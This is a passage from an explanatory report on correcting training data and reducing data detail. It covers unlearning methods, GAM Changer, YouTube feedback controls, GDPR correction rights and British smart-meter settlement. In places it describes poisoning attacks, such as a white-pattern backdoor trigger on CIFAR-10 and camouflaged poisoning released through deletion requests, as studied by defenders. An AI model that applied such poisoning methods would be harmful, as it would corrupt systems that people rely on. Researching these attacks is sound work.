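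Wu and colleagues tested Rain on a model that decides whether two database entries describe the same publication, after changing half of the "match" labels in its training data to "no match". Rain's better method scored 0.99 out of 1 at finding the false labels. The common approach of looking for records that the model fits badly scored 0.35, because the model had begun to fit the false labels too. Rain did much worse on a spam filter trained with crude labelling rules, scoring 0.12 for one rule and 0.40 for another.

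A single complaint about a total can be more useful than many complaints about individual cases. In a test with handwritten digits, Rain identified nearly all the mislabelled images from one complaint about the number of 1s. A method that relied on individual errors needed more than 200 of them to score 0.87. The user's number need not be exact, as long as it correctly indicates whether the count should be higher or lower. When the user asked for a lower count and the right one was higher, Rain looked for the wrong records.

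Rain assumes that the query and the data it runs on are correct, and that the fault lies in the training labels. It would give the wrong answer if the sudden fall came from a broken counter. It also proposes only deletions, although relabelling a mislabelled record would often save good information. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions against deliberate attacks on training data and can start from a single affected example. In its tests, retraining without the records it identified removed several kinds of attack.

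### Retraining all of the model or part of it

Once the bad records are found, the surest repair is to correct or delete them and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining may take minutes for a small model, but for a large one it may cost too much to repeat for each correction.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA training, which prepares for later removals by limiting how far any record's influence can spread. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models vote on every answer but share no information during training. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (cleverhans, 2020) gives the example of a million records split into ten shards. Removing one record means retraining one model on the 99,999 records left in its shard, instead of the 999,999 that a single model would require.

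Dividing each shard into slices further reduces retraining. Training starts with the first slice, then continues on the first two together, then the first three, and the developer saves the parameters before adding each new slice. The heating controller's nightly checkpoints work in much the same way.

Suppose a provider splits 1,000,000 records into 20 shards of 50,000, and each shard into ten slices of 5,000. A false record turns up in slice 7 of shard 12. The other 19 models stay as they are. For shard 12, the provider loads the parameters saved after slice 6 and repeats the last four stages:

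work repeated = 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 34 slices

work for the whole shard = 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 slices

The provider repeats 34/55, or 62%, of one shard's training, which is about 3% of the work for all 20 shards. If the false record had been in slice 1, the provider would have had to retrain the whole shard, or 5% of the total.

The saving disappears when bad records are scattered. If 60 are spread at random over the 20 shards, each shard has a 95% chance of containing at least one, so the provider has to retrain about 19 models. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the method stopped saving time at about three removals per shard. They had in mind individual privacy requests, which are rare, but a faulty sensor or a misunderstood labelling instruction produces thousands of bad records at once. Putting all the data from one source in the same shard would help, but each model would then learn from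 a narrower range of examples.

Smaller shards also produce weaker models. On simple tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over 5 percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 categories, the model's top five guesses included the right answer 92.87% of the time with ordinary training, and SISA lowered that rate by about 16 points. In another image test with ten shards, starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the accuracy loss to under one point.

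### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model's parameters directly. One method trains the model a little longer on the good data, in the hope that the bad data's influence fades. Another reverses the usual training step on the bad data to increase the model's error on that data.

Some methods come with a guarantee, which compares the unlearned model with a reference model trained only on the data to be kept. For any set of possible results:

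probability with the unlearned model ≤ e^ε × probability with the reference model + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, any result is at most about 11% more likely with one model than with the other. If ε is 50, a result can be up to about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely, so the guarantee is worthless.

*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) describes a method with such a guarantee. The developer saves a checkpoint some steps before the end of training. When a removal request arrives, the developer returns to that checkpoint, repeats the last steps without the unwanted data and adds random noise to the parameters. Unlike the night 9 checkpoint, this one was already trained on the unwanted data, so the noise has to hide its remaining influence.

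Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested whether such methods work as claimed. Their auditor trains a model on a random half of a set of candidate data batches, applies the method to unlearn them, and then guesses from the resulting model which batches were used. If the guesses are reliably better than chance, traces of the data remain. The auditor converts the success rate into a minimum value for ε. This minimum was very small for methods with guarantees, including rewind-to-delete, but often exceeded 50 or 60 for methods without them. The audit can disprove a claim but can't prove one, because the auditor may miss traces that remain.

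### When only some of the bad data are known

All these methods assume that someone has identified every bad record. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, examined what happens otherwise. They define the share found as:

α = bad records identified / all bad records

In one test, researchers put a small white pattern in the corner of 1% of the training images and gave all of these images the same label. The model learned to give that label to any image with the pattern. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, this took only 500 images. The researchers then removed some of the bad images, as if they had found only those, and retrained the model from scratch. Retraining brought no improvement when they removed less than 80% of the bad images. Even at 80%, the model learned the same error again from the 100 that remained.

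Researchers judge other unlearning methods by how closely they match retraining, so a method can match it perfectly and still fail here. Only Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens parameters that matter much more to the bad data than to the rest, worked when given 10% of the bad images. It also lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points. In a second test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs, and the method did not help. They suggest that the white pattern depended on a few parameters, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread across many.

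Later methods have narrowed this gap. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, improved on Selective Synaptic Dampening for hidden patterns of this kind and tested their version with as few as one known bad example. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) reports strong results for several types of corruption when between 10% and 100% of the bad data has been found. *MUBox* (2025), an independent comparison of existing methods, assumed that the model's owner had found all the bad data. Even so, the methods' success at removing planted data varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting.

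When a fault has a known source and date, searching the records is therefore more useful than improving the unlearning method. The household knows that the sensor was wrong from one morning until it was replaced, so α is 1 without anyone having to inspect individual readings.

### What the 2025 and 2026 evaluations found

Researchers have mostly found that unlearning is less complete than it looks. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that language models could stop producing the removed content while information about it remained in their internal representations. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearned image models recognised slightly altered copies of deleted examples more often than retrained models did. It also cites Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), who concluded that unlearning cannot fully clean a model trained on poisoned data.

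*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compared eleven unlearning methods for language models on four criteria: removing the target data, preserving other abilities, hiding whether a given record was in the training data, and giving the user evidence of the deletion. None met all four. The paper proposes additions that come close to meeting them all, but other researchers have not yet confirmed this.

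Not all of these failures matter for correcting errors. A trace that an expert can extract from a model's internal numbers is a serious problem if the data were a patient's records. If the data were false temperatures and the house is now at 20 °C, the trace does no harm as long as it stays inactive, but it may not. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which further training revived what a model had unlearned, in some image generators even when the new training was unrelated to the removed concept. An old error has many chances to return in a system that keeps learning every night, so the operator should also repeat the test for that error after later training.

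### Editing the learned rule

Correcting records does not help when the records are accurate but the rule learned from them is dangerous. A model trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients, probably because doctors had treated them earlier and more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have denied asthma patients the care that had kept them alive.

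Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors and data scientists edit such rules by hand. It works on generalized additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

Each f is a curve or set of bars that a person can see and redraw. For the asthma problem, the team set the asthma input's contribution to zero, so the model treated asthma patients as having average risk. They called this a cautious first step, because the true risk may be above average.

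A doctor on the team also edited a model, trained on 26,564 patients, that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its risk curve had a peak at a body temperature of about 96 °F, which made no medical sense, and dips at high fevers, which might have caused it to miss a sick child. The doctor removed the peak and smoothed out the dips.

The program previews the effects of each edit. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk fell sharply for patients over 100, and the team raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but among the 28 test patients whom the edit affected, the model wrongly classed two more as high risk. Most of the 28 were women, since women live longer. The overall accuracy figure would not have shown either fact. The program also saves every version with the reason for the edit,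 so users can return to an earlier one.

Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer rated its ease of use at 6.14 out of 7. One warned that anyone could use it to add whatever relationship they wanted. The study did not measure whether edited models lead to better care. The method also requires a model whose parts a person can read. In a large neural network, one change may affect thousands of unrelated answers. An edit does not change the training data, so the next full training will bring back the asthma rule unless someone applies the edit again.

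### YouTube's feedback buttons

Most people never see the records or rules behind a recommendation. They can try to correct the system with a few buttons, but these work only if it gives the clicks enough weight. The Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's buttons in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, a click sent YouTube a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In a control group, it sent nothing.

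The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. People compared about 44,000 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgements estimated similarity for the rest of the more than 567 million recommendations.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
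| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even the most effective button prevented less than half of the unwanted recommendations. YouTube replied that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. Some unwanted recommendations may have remained because YouTube and its users disagree about what "Not interested" should mean. The volunteers chose to install the extension, so they may have been unusually dissatisfied, but random assignment still makes the comparison between buttons fair.

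A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), ranked the controls differently. It used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page, but it had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. The accounts had a short history with one dominant interest and clicked far more persistently than most people would, which probably explains much of the difference from Mozilla's 11%. In the paper's survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% did not know the button existed.

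### Wrong and malicious corrections

A correction is new data and can also be wrong. If someone in the heated house subtracted 2 °C instead of adding it, a reading of 20 °C taken in a room at 22 °C would become 18 °C, doubling the error. Replay would then train the controller on the larger error.

Some people may submit harmful corrections on purpose. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes attacks made through removal requests. In a camouflaged attack, someone contributes harmful records along with others that cancel their effect, so the model passes its tests. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the cancelling records, as a privacy law may allow, and the harmful ones take effect. The paper's own attack needs no harmful records. The attacker contributes ordinary-looking data and later has it removed, which lowers the model's accuracy. Other attackers choose removal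 requests that make unlearning as slow as possible.

A provider may also claim to have removed data while keeping their influence, to save money or preserve accuracy, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning*. A contributor can hide a marked example among the data and test for it after the supposed deletion, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work in which a dishonest provider defeated such checks.

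Checking a correction against an independent source, such as the household's second thermometer, catches many honest mistakes. Limiting a correction's scope reduces the harm from mistakes that this check misses. A person's change to their own profile can take effect at once because it mainly affects that person, but a change to a model that serves a million people should wait for tests on cases that the person proposing it did not choose. A preview helps if it includes the groups most affected, as the edit for patients over 100 shows. The system should also save the old value before changing it and record the reason for the change.

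These safeguards burden people who are in the right. Someone wrongly recorded as a bad debtor may have to prove the error while lenders keep refusing credit. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* proposes freezing the disputed entry during the check. The system then stops acting on data that may be false without immediately accepting the person's claim, which gives the person some relief and prevents an attacker from making a permanent change.

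### Rights to correct personal data

European law already contains such a freeze. Under Article 18 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person who disputes the accuracy of their personal data can require an organisation to store the data but, with a few exceptions, not use them while it checks them. Article 16 gives people the right to have their inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and their incomplete data completed. Article 19 requires the organisation to pass a correction on to everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An organisation without provenance records will struggle to pass corrections on.

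European data protection authorities have said that the right to rectification covers a profile or score about a person as well as the data behind it. Whether it also covers the parameters of a trained model is disputed. Hamburg's authority argued in 2024 that a large language model does not itself store personal data, so people can exercise their rights over its inputs and outputs but not over the model. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious that December, saying that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each case by how likely someone is to extract personal data from the model. The argument for correcting a model is much stronger if it contains personal data.

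In 2024 the privacy organisation noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could block the information but not correct it. Blocking stops the false statement, which may be all the person needs, but it does not supply the right date and may suppress true statements about the same person. Retraining a large model to fix one date of birth would be disproportionate, so for isolated errors the best available remedy is probably a corrected record and a tested output filter. This reasoning is much weaker for a systematic error that affects thousands of people, where retraining may be the only real correction.

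In the United States, the Colorado Privacy Act has let residents correct inaccurate data that companies hold about them since July 2023, except data about them as employees or job applicants. Under Colorado's 2024 AI law, when a high-risk system contributes to an adverse decision about matters such as a job, a loan or housing, the person must have a chance to correct any false personal data the system used, and to appeal. The legislature postponed the start of that law from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and then took up a rewrite, so this right is less settled than the general one. Neither law, as passed, mentions retraining a model.

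## Reducing the detail of the data

Correcting a record requires someone to know the right value. A user who doesn't know it, or who has accurate data but wants the system to have less detail, can coarsen the data instead. If the original data are right, the coarse version is right too. A house's daily electricity total of 24 kWh is as accurate as the 48 half-hourly amounts that add up to it, but it contains less information.

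| Detail reduced | Fine version | Coarse version | What the system can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A room temperature every 5 minutes | One average an hour | Whether someone opened a window for ten minutes |
| Space | A street address | A district | Which clinic a person visited |
| Category | "Gambling video" | "Entertainment" | That the viewer watches gambling |
| Identity | One household's electricity use | The total for a group of households | Which household was away |

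A new setting usually affects only new data, so the system may keep the old detailed records until someone deletes or coarsens them. Coarsening a stored record is permanent unless a copy of the original exists, because nobody can work out 12 separate readings from their average.

### Limiting inference and smoothing noise

Coarsening data can limit what a system is able to infer or act on. Half-hourly electricity use can show when a household gets up, goes out and goes to bed. A daily total shows little more than whether anyone was at home. Coarsening can also stop an unwanted action while the rest of the system keeps working. If a heating controller annoys the occupants by turning the heat down whenever they leave a room for ten minutes, they could send it only morning, afternoon and evening summaries from the motion sensor. The controller could still learn that the house is empty on weekday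 afternoons.

The second reason is to stop a system from following noise or a faulty fine-grained signal. Suppose a thermometer's readings scatter randomly around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, and the errors are independent. The average of an hour's 12 readings scatters much less:

0.6 / √12 ≈ 0.17 °C

The way the system summarises the readings also matters. If 11 readings are 20 °C and a loose wire produces one of 80 °C, the mean is 25 °C, which would make the controller turn the heating off. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is still 20 °C.

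Smoothing delays detection, so a controller that waits for the hourly figure may detect a burst window or a failed boiler almost an hour late.

### The heating sensor's constant error

Averaging would not have helped the household whose sensor read 2 °C too low. Each reading has three parts:

reading = true temperature + constant error + random error

Averaging many readings shrinks the random error but leaves a constant error unchanged. If the room is at 22 °C and the constant error is −2 °C, the hourly averages are close to 20 °C. With the random errors from the example above, a 95% range calculated from the scatter alone would be about 19.7 to 20.3 °C. This makes the average look more trustworthy than any single reading, although it is still about 2 °C too low.

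Coarse records would also have made the later repair harder. If the sensor began reading 2 °C too low at 7 a.m. and the household had only that day's average, the readings would be wrong for 17 of the 24 hours, and the average would be 2 × 17/24 ≈ 1.4 °C too low. Adding the full 2 °C would overcorrect it, and anyone calculating the right correction would need another source for the hour of the failure.

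Pooling data from many homes dilutes one home's fault. A sensor that reads 2 °C low changes the average of 1,000 homes by only 0.002 °C, so the manufacturer's shared model would barely change. The household's own controller would still overheat the house. But if 300 of the homes had sensors from the same bad batch, all reading 2 °C low, the pooled average would be 0.6 °C too low.

### A load that disappears from the average

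Coarsening can break a function that worked well on finer data. Suppose an electric heater draws 3 kW for 20 minutes and nothing for the rest of the hour. Its hourly average is:

3 kW × 20/60 = 1 kW

If a system keeps only hourly averages, an alarm set to sound above 2 kW will miss a 3 kW load that runs for 20 minutes. With no other load, the recorded average is 1 kW if the 20 minutes fall within one hour, or 0.5 kW in each hour if they are split equally between two.

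Lowering the alarm's threshold does not solve this, because the hourly average no longer contains the information that distinguished the heater from a 1 kW appliance running for the whole hour. Both produce the same average, so any threshold that triggers the alarm for one also triggers it for the other.

The general problem is that a calculation on averaged data can give a different result from the average of the same calculation on the detailed data. For a function f and a varying quantity x:

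f(mean of x) ≠ mean of f(x), in general

For the alarm, f is 1 when the load is above 2 kW and 0 otherwise. In the detailed data, f is 1 for a third of the hour, so its mean is 1/3, but f is 0 when applied to the hourly average of 1 kW.

The two sides are equal when f is a straight line. At a fixed price per unit, for example, a household's bill is the same whether the supplier adds up 48 half-hourly readings or uses the daily total. They can differ greatly when f curves. At a steady voltage, the heat that a cable gives off rises with the square of the load:

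mean of x² = (20/60) × 3² = 3

(mean of x)² = 1² = 1

A program that estimates the cable's heating from the hourly average load would get a third of the true value. The square of the average load is lower than the average of the squared load by exactly the load's variance, which is 2 here, so the estimate gets worse as the load varies more within the hour.

### Confidence on degraded data

A learned system may also not detect that its data have become less informative. This matters most when the system hands off cases based on its own confidence. Some services, for example, save energy with a model cascade, in which a small model answers first and passes low-confidence cases to a larger one.

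Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested such a pair on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The small model passed a picture to the large one when its confidence was below 70%. On clean pictures, the pair was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the large model alone, and caused about 60% of the large model's carbon emissions.

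The researchers then added noise to the pictures. At the mildest level, the large model was still right 84% of the time and the small one 67%. But the small model's confidence had become a poor guide to which pictures it should pass on. On a scale where 0 is random routing and 1 is ideal, the quality of its choices fell from 0.686 to 0.35 under noise. Mitra and colleagues estimate that the poorer routing lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points. That figure can only be rough, because the two models were 17 points apart at the one noise level for which the paper gives both results.

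On a harder task with 100 categories, severe noise reduced both models to less than 10% accuracy, so better routing could not have helped.

Gradual damage was harder to notice. In sequences of 30 increasingly degraded frames, the pair's accuracy on the ten-category task fell to between 80% and 85%. The small model should have passed on more pictures, but the share it passed on fell from about 50% to between 34% and 39%. Its answers also changed less from frame to frame than on clean pictures, so an operator who monitored only their stability would have thought the system had improved.

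This experiment tested corrupted data, not data that a user had chosen to coarsen. The nearest condition was pixelation, but the paper reports only an average for pixelation and three other digital effects. That group did less harm than noise. The experiment shows how a system can lose accuracy and its warning signal together when both depend on the same data, but it doesn't measure how much a privacy setting would reduce performance. Deliberate coarsening has an advantage over corruption because whoever does it can notify the system.

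### Preparing a system for coarser data

The simplest way to tell a program how detailed its data is would be to attach a resolution label to every record. The label gives the period or area the value covers, how the system summarised it, and whether it is a measurement or an estimate, as in "1 kW, mean over 60 minutes, measured". Without the label, a program designed for 5-minute values might copy the hourly average into 12 slots and treat the copies as 12 separate, identical measurements.

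The label also lets a program widen its uncertainty to match the data. If the hourly average is 1 kW, the load may have been above 2 kW for any time from zero to just under 30 minutes, since 30 minutes at 2 kW would use the entire 1 kWh. The alarm should therefore output "unknown". An average of 2.5 kW would prove that the load was above 2 kW at some point.

A function that needs the lost detail should turn itself off and show that it is off. The household can then buy a separate alarm instead of relying on one that cannot sound. If the function protects someone's health, as an insulin pump's automatic dosing does, turning it off means switching to a tested fallback mode.

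A better design may avoid the loss. The meter could check the load every few seconds but send only an hourly average, plus a single message if the load goes above 2 kW. The company receiving the data would learn about the rare events that matter but not the household's routine.

Learned models also need to be prepared for coarser data. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues showed in *Fixing the Train-Test Resolution Discrepancy* (2019) that image classifiers lose accuracy when objects appear at a different size in use than in training, and that briefly retraining a small part of the model at the new resolution helps. For the heating controller, the manufacturer could train the model on the same history at 5-minute, hourly and daily resolution, with the resolution label as an input. It should then test each resolution separately, because a model that does well on 5-minute data and badly on daily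 data might still have a good average score.

#### Models that leave the missing input out

When a user withholds an input completely, many systems fill the gap with a guess, which statisticians call imputation. The developer can instead train a reduced-feature model, which doesn't use that input. Suppose the heating controller normally uses the outdoor temperature, the time and a motion sensor, and the occupants turn the motion sensor off. Imputation might enter the most common value, "someone is at home", at all hours, and the controller would heat the house even when it was empty. A model trained on only the time and the outdoor temperature would learn that the house needs little heat on weekday afternoons.

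Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007) compared reduced models with two common kinds of imputation in *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models*. They used 15 data sets and mainly tested classification trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions about the inputs. One kind of imputation predicts the missing value from the other inputs. The other follows every possible branch of the tree and weights the answers by how common each branch was in training. Each kind did better than the other under some conditions, but the reduced models were consistently more accurate than both, sometimes by a large margin. They also found signs that the same holds for logistic regression and for groups of trees.

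The drawback is that a provider needs a separate model for each combination of inputs that users can withhold, which for ten inputs means 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost therefore also tested mixed methods that keep reduced models for some combinations and use imputation for the rest. These beat imputation alone even when they stored only a few models. A provider can also limit users to a few choices, such as three privacy settings, so that it needs only three models.

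### Coarsening at random

A provider that receives detailed data from some people and coarse data from others will usually estimate the missing detail from the people who supplied it. In *Ignorability and Coarse Data* (1991), the statisticians Heitjan and Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the reason why some data are coarse. They called the condition coarsening at random. If C is the coarse record and x is a true value that fits it, the condition is:

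P(C | x) is the same for every x in C

In words, the chance of getting that coarse record must not depend on which of the possible values is the true one.

Suppose someone comes home at a random time between 6 and 8 p.m. On some days, chosen by a coin toss, the heating system records only "between 6 and 8". The condition holds, and 7 p.m. is a fair estimate of the average arrival time on those days. Suppose instead that the person hides the exact time only after staying out past 7. The true average for the coarse records is then 7.30 p.m., and a system that uses 7 p.m. will be half an hour too early on average. The system could also learn from the setting itself that the person came home late, because they hide the time only on those days.

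Differences between people cause the same bias. This bias does not shrink as more people share their data, since the missing group remains different. Sometimes known facts can account for the difference. For example, if people in flats withhold more data than people in houses, the provider can estimate the two groups separately. But the coarse data alone can't show whether such an adjustment is sufficient, because it lacks the necessary detail. The provider can check by asking a random sample of those who withhold data to share it for a limited time.

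### Britain's smart meters

Millions of households in Britain can choose how detailed their electricity meter data is. Large suppliers operated 21.8 million smart electricity meters in homes in Great Britain at the end of 2025, and 20.6 million of them were working in smart mode, according to pv magazine's *Stricter rules for energy retailers as UK smart meter deployment slows* (2026).

In *Electricity Retail Market-wide Half-hourly Settlement* (2021), the energy regulator, Ofgem, decided how little detail new customers may provide. Ofgem's *Decision to modify electricity supply licence condition 47* (2022) added the full rules to suppliers' licences on 3 November 2022.

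| Household | Default detail | What it may choose instead |
|---|---|---|
| Smart meter installed before 3 November 2022, with no new supplier or contract since | Daily | Half-hourly or monthly |
| Smart meter installed, or new supplier or contract chosen, since that date | Half-hourly | Daily |
| Tariff with charges calculated from half-hourly use | Half-hourly | Nothing coarser |

A supplier has to notify customers in the second group and wait seven days for an objection before it collects half-hourly data, unless they agree sooner. Customers in the third group have no choice because their bills depend on half-hourly data. E.ON Next's *Market wide half hourly settlement* tells customers that a time-of-use tariff, on which prices vary through the day, would not work correctly without this data.

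These rules cover settlement, which works out how much electricity each supplier's customers used in every half-hour so that the supplier can pay for it. Billing may have its own setting, as ScottishPower's *How does data sharing for customers with smart meters work?* describes a separate choice of half-hourly, daily or monthly readings for bills. A household that changes one setting should check the other.

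#### Estimating the missing half-hours

Settlement needs a figure for every half-hour even when a household provides only a daily total. A central system calculates load shapes, which show how use by similar customers varied through the day, from meters that do supply half-hourly data. MHHS Programme's *Milestone Updates* records the approval to switch this system on in September 2025. The company that processes a household's readings then spreads the daily total over that shape:

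estimated use in a half-hour = household's daily total × that half-hour's share of similar households' daily use

Suppose a household uses 20 kWh in a day, and similar households use 4% of their electricity between 5.30 and 6 p.m. The estimate for that half-hour is 0.8 kWh. But this household used half of its electricity to charge a car overnight, and actually used only 0.4 kWh in that half-hour. The daily total is right, and so is a flat-rate bill, but the supplier has to pay for 0.4 kWh of expensive evening electricity that its customer didn't use. The supplier therefore gains little from encouraging that household to charge the car at night.

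Ecotricity's *Market Wide Half Hourly Settlement (MHHS)* warns customers who opt out that their half-hourly use will be estimated, which is less accurate. The estimates will be needed for a long time. *BSCP701*, a procedure from Elexon, the company that runs settlement, has sections on load shapes and estimation in the version that takes effect on 5 November 2026.

Errors for single households matter less if they cancel out across a supplier's customers, but the rules make this less likely. Households charged by their half-hourly use cannot withhold those data, and their tariffs can reward them for avoiding the evening peak. Households that opt out are on other tariffs, and those on a flat rate get no such reward. As a group, households that opt out may therefore use a larger share of their electricity in the evening than the load shape indicates, unless the system calculates separate shapes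 for different kinds of tariff.

In an invented example, 800 households share their data and use 0.40 kWh each in an evening half-hour, while 200 withhold their data and use 0.50 kWh each. All 1,000 have the same daily total. Together they use 320 + 100 = 420 kWh in that half-hour, but applying the sharing households' average to everyone gives an estimate of 1,000 × 0.40 = 400 kWh, almost 5% too low. The percentage error would be the same if 8 million households shared their data and 2 million withheld theirs.

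#### The dispute over the opt-out

Ofgem received 11 responses when it consulted on the licence rules, and some respondents objected to the opt-out. One warned that too many people might use it and reduce the benefits of half-hourly settlement, which Ofgem had put at between £1.6 billion and £4.5 billion by 2045. Another wanted half-hourly collection from everyone by default. Ofgem kept the opt-out to balance people's control over their data against the value of detailed data to everyone, and promised to review the evidence once the new system was running.

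One response described how an opt-out could hide a household's reaction to prices. Someone on a simple day-and-night tariff that does not need half-hourly data might move their washing to the night and then opt out. Settlement would treat the household like one on a single rate, so the supplier would pay for daytime electricity that the household had not used.

For small businesses whose meters could not switch to monthly readings, the draft rules also required the supplier both to erase the half-hourly data and to use them for settlement. Ofgem resolved this conflict by requiring the supplier to take all reasonable steps to change the meter's setting, and to use the half-hourly data until it succeeded. It reasoned that adding the readings into a monthly total would give little privacy if the supplier had already seen the detail. Reducing the detail therefore protects people best when it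 is done on the device, before the data are sent.

By 28 July 2026, half of Britain's electricity meter points had moved to the new settlement, according to SmartestEnergy's *Half-hourly metering milestone reached* (2026). Its May 2026 update, *Half-hourly metering milestone* (2026), gave May 2027 as the expected completion date.

Many meters lack detailed data for reasons unrelated to anyone's choice. The energy data consultancy Stark estimated that about 11.6 million meters, roughly one in three, fail to send accurate half-hourly data, New Energy World reported. That number may include many traditional meters, since pv magazine counted 7.8 million of those in homes, plus 1.1 million smart meters working in traditional mode. The settlement system estimates half-hourly use for smart meters it cannot reach, as it does for traditional meters. If weak signals are more common in the countryside,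 these gaps are not random either.

### Approximate location on phones

Phones let users choose, for each app, whether to share a less precise location. Apple added a switch for precise location to the iPhone in 2020, and Google gave Android users a choice between precise and approximate location in 2021. On Android, an approximate location covers about 3 square kilometres, while a precise one is usually accurate to within 50 metres.

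A circle of 3 square kilometres has a radius of about 1 kilometre, which is precise enough for a weather forecast but not for directions at the next junction. The problem is less obvious in an app that lists the nearest pharmacies. If the app treats the centre of the circle as the user's position, it may rank a pharmacy 300 metres away below one that is a kilometre further. A better design would show all the pharmacies in the area without ranking them by distance, or let the user type an address.

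Both companies apply some of the remedies described above. An app can check which level of detail it may use, and this setting acts as a resolution label. On an iPhone, an app with only approximate location cannot use the function that detects when someone enters or leaves a particular place, because that function would not work reliably. An app can also request precise location for a single task, as a taxi app might do only when the user orders a car. Google tells developers that their apps should still work with only approximate location, but some functions can't, and an app may keep asking for precise location until the user gives in.

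To hide a phone's exact location, Android's published source code shifts the position by a random distance that changes only slowly, then rounds the result to a grid. If the phone only rounded each position, an app could tell exactly when its user crossed from one grid square to the next. If the phone instead added a new random error each time, the app could average many positions to find the true one.

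### How much detail a service needs

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. This is hard to apply to a recommender, because nobody has defined how good its recommendations need to be. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) tested two possible definitions on ratings of films and places. The first lets a service reduce its data as long as average quality across all users stays above a set level, while the second requires quality to stay above that level for each user.

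They found that recommenders could use much less data without a substantial fall in average quality, but some users lost more than others. For example, if ten people have equal prediction errors and one person's error doubles, the average rises by only 10%. The first definition might allow that, but the second would not. A provider testing a coarser setting should therefore check the users who lose most as well as the average.

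Later work suggests that the amount of data needed differs from person to person. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, designed a method that asks for one item at a time and stops when further answers are unlikely to change the decision. In some of their tests, the model was as accurate with as little as 10% of a person's information as with all of it. For example, an applicant whose income is far above a loan's minimum might not have to answer questions about smaller assets. The method works when a decision is clear early, and it needs a model already trained on other people's complete records.

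In *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, Shanmugam, Diaz and colleagues (2022) use a model's early improvement to estimate how much it would gain from more training data, so that a company can stop collecting when the expected gain becomes too small.

Reducing data does not guarantee a matching gain in privacy. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Tran and colleagues (2024) tested several minimisation methods and found that the privacy they provided did not match what people expect from minimisation. The methods kept the data most useful for predictions, which can also be the most revealing.

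### Identifying people from coarse data

Combining households' data hides individual habits only if the group is large enough. One response to Ofgem's consultation cited 2015 research from University College London, which concluded that data from at least nine households must be combined to keep them anonymous. Ofgem decided not to set a minimum number because suppliers combine data in different ways and at different stages. It left suppliers to follow data protection law.

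A fixed minimum group size would not have been enough by itself. If a company publishes the total for ten households and another total for nine of them, anyone can subtract one from the other to find the tenth household's use. The same can happen over time when one household leaves the group.

Records of movement are especially hard to make anonymous. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people. The records gave only the hour and the nearest phone mast, but four of these points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Someone who knew where a person was at four different times could therefore probably find that person's whole record, even without a name on it.

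Making the records coarser did little to stop people from being singled out. The researchers found that the share of people who could be singled out fell roughly with the tenth root of the loss of detail. Making the data 10 times coarser would reduce that share by only about a fifth, and halving it would take data about 1,000 times coarser. Data that coarse would be useless for most purposes. A system that keeps fewer records of each person, or deletes them sooner, better protects someone who needs to stay anonymous than one that keeps a long history in less detail.

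## How an override breaks connected systems

When a British household switches its meter to daily readings, the settlement system has to fill in the day's 48 half-hourly values another way. Many overrides cause similar problems for connected programs, which may have adjusted to a system's old output, including its errors.

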